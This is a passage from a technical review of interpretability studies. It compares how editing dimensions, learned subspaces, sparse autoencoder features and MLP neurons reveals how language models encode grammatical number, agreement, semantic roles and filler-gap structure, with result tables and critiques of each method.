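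One unit it compares comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a hidden vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. The aim is to undo superposition by giving each feature its own entry. The table shows average scores for six attributes of cities that the researchers kept out of training.

| What the edit replaces | Intended attribute changed | Other attributes unchanged |
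|---|---|---|
| Set of dimensions, trained for the change only | 61.0% | 52.6% |
| Set of dimensions, trained for both goals | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| Learned subspace, trained for the change only | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Learned subspace, trained for both goals | 57.1% | 89.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 23.7% | 81.9% |

Swapping sets of dimensions caused the intended change about as often as swapping the most selective subspaces, but with far more side effects. Training against side effects raised the subspaces' score for leaving other attributes alone by 38.5 points and the dimensions' score by only 11.2. We'd expect this if the features overlap on the dimensions, because a mask can only include or exclude a whole dimension and so can't separate two features within it.

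*RAVEL*'s main score is the average of the two scores, which can be misleading. An edit that did nothing would almost never change the intended attribute and would almost always leave the others alone, so it would average close to 50%. Across all five types of entity, sets of dimensions trained only to change the intended attribute averaged 52.2% on new entities, learned subspaces 56.5%, and subspaces trained for both goals 60.1%. Replacing the whole vector averaged 40.5%, which is worse than doing nothing. A report on a role swap should therefore give both scores separately. After swapping a role, the researcher can count how often the nurse is still singular, still a person and still the first noun mentioned.

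Some side effects remain whichever unit the researcher uses. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Continent and language were easier to separate. For verbs, *RAVEL* includes the past-tense form ("wrote") and the third-person singular form ("writes"). Editing a set of dimensions changed the past-tense form in 88.7% of cases but left the other attributes alone in only 16.3%. A subspace trained to do both left the other attributes alone in 88.4% of cases but changed the past-tense form in only 1.2%. The two forms share most of their spelling, so a model may have no separate record of each. These scores come from tests of recalling a particular verb's forms, so they don't show whether tense or number has its own dimensions in a sentence.

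The comparison is also unfair to sparse autoencoders. *RAVEL* chose the autoencoder features with a classifier but trained the dimension sets and subspaces on the effects of edits. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed this by training the same kind of mask over plain dimensions, sparse autoencoder features and principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. It also used larger, publicly available autoencoders.

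The next table gives each method's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B at its best layer. The first three columns are for attributes of cities. The last is for the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, which is closer to the order of mention that complicates tests of roles.

| What the edit replaces | Continent | Country | Language | Position of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
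| Learned subspace | 83% | 64% | 70% | 91% |
| Set of dimensions | 80% | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Set of principal components | 74% | 54% | 57% | 74% |
| Set of sparse autoencoder features | 72% | 57% | 57% | 65% |
| Whole vector | 62% | 53% | 57% | 68% |

Only half of the city tests require a change, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. Sets of dimensions did better than sparse autoencoder features in every column. Mueller and colleagues conclude that plain dimensions are a strong baseline, that sparse autoencoder features do not improve on them, and that learned directions are generally better than both. The gap between dimensions and subspaces was small for continent and large for position.

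On the sentences about Mary and John, the gap was smaller still. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate two signals in GPT-2's attention heads that indicate which name to avoid, one based on the name's position and one on the name itself. They measured the squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences. For the position signal, the error was 2.20 with a learned subspace, 2.22 with a set of dimensions and 2.45 with whole heads. For the name signal, it was 2.08, 2.35 and 2.82. None of these units fitted closely, since an error of 2.2 means that predictions were typically off by about 1.5 logits, when the predicted lead of the right name without any edit was only 2.8.

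All of these tests used sets of dimensions, so they don't show how much a single dimension can do. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) give a rough idea in *CausalGym*, where they edited Pythia models along one direction at a time on 29 tasks, nearly all grammatical. In the one-billion-parameter model, copying along a direction trained with DAS shifted the log-odds between the two continuations by 10.74 on average, compared with 3.66 for a probe's direction and 0.03 for a random one. (After an adjustment for how well each method could impose arbitrary answers, the probe's direction scored higher than the DAS direction, at 4.24 to 3.34.) If the dimensions of the residual stream behave like random directions, swapping a typical one should have about as little effect, though the best of the 2,048 dimensions could do much better.

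### The evidence for MLP neurons

The masks in these benchmarks covered dimensions of the residual stream and of attention heads. Arora and colleagues, in their study of circuits in the neuron basis, asked whether MLP neurons do better. They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on subject-verb agreement, left the top k alone, and set all other units of the same type to their average values. They then measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms remained, on a scale where 0 is the level with every unit averaged and 1 is the level in the intact model. They also averaged only the top k, to see whether the remaining units could produce the right agreement without them.

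Within a single feed-forward block, the MLP neurons carry all the information in the block's output, yet a circuit needed about 100 times fewer neurons than output dimensions. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons work better because they form a privileged basis. Their number may also help, since 14,336 neurons per layer leave more room for features to separate than 4,096 dimensions do.

When they ranked neurons with RelP, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect scores in both directions, counting a neuron separately at each token. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token. Sparse autoencoder features gave circuits of similar size. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, while an autoencoder only approximates the hidden vector and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. MLP neurons also gave much smaller circuits than block outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

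Changing a single neuron can sometimes change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the value of one neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, at least one of these factors changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

This is the best case for working with individual neurons, and it weakens the common assumption that features are hopelessly scattered across them, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. One of the highest-ranked neurons for agreement, number 12,056 in layer 19, takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, so swapping it could affect either feature. A circuit of 200 neurons for grammatical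 number also doesn't show whether a few neurons encode a relation such as "agent of this verb".

### Redundant copies of syntactic information

Superposition puts several features in one dimension. A model can also store the same information in many dimensions, which makes single swaps look ineffective for a different reason.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such copies in BERT. They split the 768 dimensions at layer 4 into a first and a second half, and used mutual information, measured in nats, to estimate how much each half reveals about a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. If the two halves held entirely separate information about depth, their scores would add up to the score of the whole vector.

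| BERT version | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Trained to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Either half of the vector alone reveals nearly as much about depth as the whole vector, so both halves must contain much of that information. Depth is a simpler property than a relation between two particular words. The estimates also don't show which half the model uses.

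Duplicate copies of a feature can cause a false negative even when the model relies on syntax. Suppose a vector holds two identical copies of a word's role, and the later layers use the first while a probe learns from the second. An edit guided by the probe changes only the second copy, so the model's answer stays the same. If the later layers instead add the two copies, swapping one makes them cancel, which removes the role without reversing it.

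To fix this, Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step. The probe then has to learn from every copy, and edits guided by it change all of them. They tested this on "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall", where the missing verb could be singular or plural depending on the parse. Edits guided by ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's verb predictions. Hiding 40% of the vector during training made the effect much larger.

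Tucker, Qian and Levy had earlier found no sign that a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions used syntax. With the new probes, the 2022 study found evidence that some fine-tuned models do, and edits that added syntactic information improved a question-answering model's performance. The new edits probably changed more of the vector than the old ones, which could explain part of their larger effect. The size of the change does less to explain the improved performance, because merely disrupting the vector should make the answers worse.

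The closest equivalent for a dimension swap is the test that detects a majority vote, in which a random half of the other dimensions are swapped first.

The amount of redundancy seems to depend on the model, the property and the unit. When Arora and colleagues set only their roughly 200 agreement neurons to average values, Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all of the preference for the right verb form that its MLP neurons supply. The other MLP neurons therefore had no redundant copy that could compensate, at least for grammatical number in these simple sentences.

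## What neuron-level tests have found about syntax

Most neuron-level tests of syntax are about agreement, such as the match between "keys" and "are". Agreement is easy to score because researchers only have to compare the model's probabilities for two forms of a word. It also depends on a relation, since the model must pick the right noun to match with the verb. A unit that matters for agreement could therefore carry the noun's number, its link to the verb, or both.

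### Grammatical number in a few units

The earliest results came from LSTMs. Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, zeroed units one at a time and measured how well the network matched verbs to subjects. Only a few units mattered. LSTM units are good candidates for having a single meaning because they pass through nonlinear functions separately, as MLP neurons do. But zeroing them one at a time can miss units that work together, such as unit 79 in the subsets of De Cao and colleagues. It also can't distinguish a unit that holds a noun's number from one that marks the noun as the subject, since losing either would harm agreement.

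Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, gave each neuron in a transformer the value it would have had if the subject had the other number, rather than deleting its value, and measured the natural indirect effect. Each neuron is one dimension of the hidden vector, so BERT has 9,984 neurons, 768 for the embeddings and 768 for each of its 12 layers. They tested BERT-type models and XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model, on up to 200 sentences per structure in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish.

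For each structure, they listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects. In English, the lists for different structures overlapped far more than expected by chance, since two random lists of 30 would share at least one neuron only 8.6% of the time. The agreement lists shared almost no neurons with the lists for two baselines, one based on common word pairs such as "police officer" and the other on stereotypical descriptions such as "red apple". Across languages, the overlap was low but above chance in XGLM, and mostly no higher than chance in multilingual BERT.

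The baselines show that the top agreement neurons don't just track words that often occur together. But neither baseline involves grammatical number, so a neuron that marks every plural noun, whatever its role, would pass both. The edit also favours such neurons. In "The doctor near the cars", changing "doctor" to "doctors" leaves it as the subject, so a dimension that only marks the subject keeps its value and has no effect. The table shows which verb form a model should prefer after this edit and two others if the dimension has a single function.

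| Edit to "The doctor near the cars" | Dimension carries number | Dimension marks the subject |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" gets the value of "doctors" in "The doctors near the cars" | plural | singular |
| Swap between "doctor" and "cars" | plural | plural |
| Each noun gets its own value from "The cars near the doctor" | singular | plural |

The plain swap can't distinguish number from role, because the nouns differ in both. The last edit separates them by reversing the roles while each noun keeps its number. It also reverses the order of the nouns, so it would need a control for order of mention. Mueller and colleagues made only the first kind of edit, so their results are evidence about number.

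Mueller and colleagues also edited neurons jointly, adding them in batches from the top of the ranking. When the verb directly followed the subject in English, the effect peaked with 5.8% of neurons edited in BERT, 16.5% in XGLM and 25% in GPT-2. With a relative clause in between, almost every additional batch raised the effect in XGLM, so the information seems to be spread over most of its neurons. In multilingual BERT, the effect peaked at about 340 for simple agreement, although editing every neuron had an effect close to 0. They infer that tests of behaviour underestimate how sensitive the model is to syntax, but choosing neurons for their positive effects inflates the peak.

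Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, traced grammatical number to a much smaller set of neurons. They gave BERT sentences like "Carl cures those horses" with the determiner ("those") hidden, and used integrated gradients to find the MLP neurons that contributed most to predicting the right word. They found one neuron for most combinations of a noun with "this" or "that", and another for every combination with "these" or "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural determiners and raised that of most singular ones, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "every".

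Yet editing the two neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong determiner. The average probability of "this" rose by a factor of about 4.2 and that of "these" fell by a factor of about 2.2, which together shift the logit difference by about 2.2. Although substantial, this shift reverses a choice only if the right word's lead was smaller, which may explain why so few choices changed.

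Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final decision. Zeroing is a weak test of this because switching off the plural neuron doesn't switch on the singular one. Giving both neurons their values from a sentence with a singular noun would switch the plural neuron off and the singular one on. The side effects they found are stronger evidence against the idea of a number neuron. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect word frequencies as well as grammar.

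### Whether different kinds of agreement share units

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* examines whether models use the same dimensions for three kinds of agreement: verbs with their subjects, "these" with its noun, and "herself" with the person it refers to. The study covers seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and uses BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 kinds of sentence pair. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one.

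For each kind of pair, the researchers read the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They selected the 1% of dimensions whose absolute values were most reliably larger for one type of sentence than for the other. Counting each layer's dimensions separately, they selected 768 in GPT-2 XL and 1,310 in Mistral 7B. Selections from two halves of the data shared 63 to 95% of their dimensions, compared with 1% by chance. The overlap was about 1% when the researchers relabelled half of the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical and repeated the selection.

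Zeroing the selected dimensions lowered accuracy on new pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random dimensions. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Stable selections did not predict large drops, so repeatedly finding the same dimensions is no evidence that the model depends on them.

The dimensions selected for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15 to 23% on average, but they overlapped with those selected for other constructions by only 6 to 8%. The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside these models. One of their controls makes this less clear. They replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar, and selected the dimensions that responded. These overlapped with the agreement dimensions by 13%,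 nearly as much as some kinds of agreement overlap with each other.

The shared dimensions might also respond to any kind of mismatch. The model has usually processed the error by the last token, and a general error signal would appear in every agreement list without encoding number or which words belong together. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested how much the shared dimensions in particular contribute to agreement. To support a claim about a relation, they would also need to change the values at one of several possible subjects and check whether the verb then agrees with a different noun.

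The BERT neurons that Niu and colleagues list in an appendix suggest another way to group these cases. For each relation, they ran some searches in which the model has to supply the noun and others in which it has to supply the word that agrees with the noun. Layer numbers in the table start from 0, so layer 11 is the last.

| Word the model supplies | Singular neurons | Plural neurons |
|---|---|---|
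| Determiner ("those horses") | 2096 in layer 10 | 1094 in layer 9 |
| Noun after a determiner ("that grocery store") | 34 neurons, including 1350 in layer 11 | 27 neurons, including 1178 in layer 10 and 2995 in layer 11 |
| Noun before a verb ("the dress crumples") | 1350 in layer 11 | 1178 in layer 10 and 2995 in layer 11 |
| Verb ("Jeffrey hasn't") | 455 in layer 10, 153 and 1541 in layer 11 | 1073 and 1307 in layer 11 |

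All three neurons for a noun before a verb also appear in the lists for a noun after a determiner, which is a different kind of agreement. The two determiner neurons don't appear in those lists, although the kind of agreement is the same. These neurons therefore seem to depend more on the type of word the model is about to produce than on the relation between the two words.

This is compatible with the finding of shared dimensions, because the two methods test different stages. Niu and colleagues searched for neurons that help produce a particular word, whereas the BLiMP study compared vectors at the end of a complete sentence. A model could use different neurons to choose determiners and verbs and still represent mismatches in the same dimensions.

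### Damage to grammar and to other abilities

Zeroing many units may harm grammar only because it harms the whole model. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the most careful control for this. The paper studies pre-activations, the numbers that enter an MLP neuron's nonlinear function. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a smoother function than ReLU that lets small negative values through, and the paper examines whether these values do anything useful.

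They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activation distributions deviated most from a bell curve, and set those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. For comparison, they made the same edit to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, adding more neurons until the model predicted ordinary text about as badly as after the first edit. This took 20 to 50% of all neurons, depending on the model. Editing a random 1% barely affected grammar.

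The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. TSE is a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs on subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. The last column averages eight tests of science knowledge, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

| Model and neurons edited | TSE | BLiMP | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
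| Llama 3.1 8B, selected 1% | −29.2 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, matched 40% | +1.5 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B, selected 1% | −30.0 | −5.4 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B, matched 50% | +2.6 | −0.5 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, selected 1% | −6.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, matched 20% | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, the selected neurons matter much more for grammar, and the matched ones matter much more for other abilities. TSE accuracy fell to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kong and colleagues avoided one common bias by choosing the neurons by the shape of their distributions rather than by their effect on grammar. The separation did not hold in Qwen, where intervening on the selected neurons did slightly more damage to both grammar and other abilities. The drops were much smaller on BLiMP, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

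These neurons may make a quite basic contribution to grammar. In Llama, compared with the matched edit, the edit mainly made the model worse at predicting determiners, auxiliaries, punctuation and similar tokens, not nouns or verbs. Edits to the earliest layers did the most harm. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates "for" from "the" by giving both words negative values of different sizes. These results would make sense if the neurons helped the model tell function words apart, which it needs to do before it can work out how words relate. To show that the neurons carry a relation, Kong and colleagues would have to hold the words constant and vary only which noun is the subject of which verb.

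They also reversed the sign of the negative outputs, which keeps their size but makes them wrong. Reversing them in 2% of Llama's neurons raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.5 to 2,277. Zeroing the negative pre-activations of the same share of neurons only doubled the perplexity. As with the dimensions that Antverg and Belinkov shifted in multilingual BERT, wrong values had a much larger effect than missing ones.

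### Tests closer to a relation

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for individual neurons that handle roles such as agent and time. The model reads a question like "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and a small added layer marks the words that answer it. They looked for patterns in MLP activity that separate the roles, selected the neurons that contributed most to each pattern, and set those neurons to zero. The table shows how this changed the F1 score for the same role. F1 measures how well the marked words overlap with the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

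| Model | Agent neurons zeroed | Time neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | not given |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | not given |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Random neurons changed the score by at most 0.4. The effect of the agent neurons shrinks as the models grow, and Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models spread the agent role across more of the network. In models they trained themselves, the effect became positive, and zeroing the agent neurons raised the largest model's score by 14.4 points. This was a single run with a starting score of 9.6, so it is weak evidence that the neurons were lowering the score.

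A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that the method selects at most 20 neurons per layer, which is 3.9% of a layer's MLP neurons in the smallest model Griffiths and Musolesi trained and 0.65% in the largest. Editing a smaller share would have less effect. This can't explain all of the decline, because the effect of the time neurons grew between the two GPT-2 models. Griffiths and Musolesi also zeroed entire attention and MLP layers one at a time. In the larger GPT-2, more of these layers were needed to account for 80% of the effect on agents, but their share of all layers fell from 47% to 44%, which does not suggest that the role had become more spread out.

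A lower score also doesn't show what the neurons encode, because the model might have chosen the patient instead of the agent or marked unrelated words. An "agent" neuron could be tracking subjects or word order instead. This might explain why Denning and colleagues, who compared active and passive sentences, found little sign of roles in subsets of GPT-2's hidden units. Griffiths and Musolesi would need to test passives separately and swap the neurons' values between agent and patient. If the neurons carry the role, the model should then name the patient when asked for the agent.

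In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) exchanged values along learned directions rather than single dimensions. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes earlier. "Who" is called the filler, and the empty place after the verb is called the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in Pythia models that encodes this difference. They copied the value along that direction from the first sentence into the second, and measured how much this raised the probability of a full stop relative to "him".

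They repeated this for seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". Directions trained on six also worked on the seventh. In sentences with one clause, the transfer was significantly stronger than in two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, with the same choice between a full stop and "him". A direction that simply made a full stop more likely should therefore have worked there too.

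Success on a construction left out of training is better evidence of a general grammatical mechanism than any of the results for individual units. A direction trained to have a large effect might succeed by accident on the construction it was trained on, but that is less likely on a new one. However, the test only shows whether the model expects a gap, so a direction could pass by marking that an object is still missing, without linking the gap to a particular filler. Boguraev and colleagues could test for this link with sentences that contain two fillers and two verbs. If the direction carries the link, exchanging its values between the fillers should make each verb take the other's filler as its object.

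The direction was also less general than a rule of grammar. Transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing. Directions from one-clause sentences worked at the start of a longer sentence such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked", but they largely stopped working at the first verb and partly recovered by the second.

### Comparing the methods

| Study | Unit | Edit | Side effects measured | Property |
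|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Dimension | Value taken from a sentence with the other number | No, but separate word-pair baselines | Number of a noun |
| Niu and colleagues | MLP neuron | Set to zero | Other determiners and adjectives | Number, in the choice of a word |
| *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* | Dimension | Set to zero | Not in the main tests | Whether a sentence is grammatical |
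| Kong and colleagues | MLP neuron | Negative pre-activations set to zero | Eight tests of other abilities | Whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Griffiths and Musolesi | MLP neuron | Set to zero | Score over all roles | Semantic role, which is relational |
| Boguraev and colleagues | Learned direction | Value taken from another sentence | Two control tasks | Presence of a gap, which is part of a relation |

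None of these studies swaps the values of individual units to test a relation. Two take values from another sentence, but they test grammatical number or a learned direction. The one that looks for individual role neurons sets them to zero.

The studies consistently find that some units matter more for grammar than others. The selected units usually have far more effect than random ones, and in most of the studies they make up a small part of the model, though the size of that part varies widely. Niu and colleagues edit one or two neurons, while 1% of the MLP neurons in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B is about 4,600. The estimate also depends on the criterion, since producing the largest possible effect takes many more units than producing any reliable change in probability.

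The results conflict on which layers contain the important units. Niu and colleagues find theirs in the last few layers of BERT, while Kong and colleagues do the most damage by zeroing neurons in the first layers of Llama. The difference in methods could explain this. A search for neurons that raise the probability of a particular word tends to find those that write almost directly to the output. Zeroing neurons in an early layer disrupts everything later layers compute from them, so it can have a large effect even if those neurons do only preliminary work.

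Findings on model size conflict in a similar way. Griffiths and Musolesi find that agent neurons matter less in larger models, and Niu and colleagues report weaker effects in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2. Yet Kong and colleagues nearly eliminated TSE performance in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is probably because they edited 1% of the neurons, while the other studies edited only a handful, which is a smaller share of a larger model. The evidence therefore suggests that each neuron matters less as models grow, but not that grammar takes up a larger share of the network.

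In the BLiMP study, zeroing the selected dimensions did a lot of damage in Gemma-3-4B but hardly any in DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model may not use those dimensions for grammar, or it may hold the same information elsewhere, as multilingual BERT apparently did with gender. Zeroing doesn't settle which explanation is right, but giving the dimensions values from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number would help.
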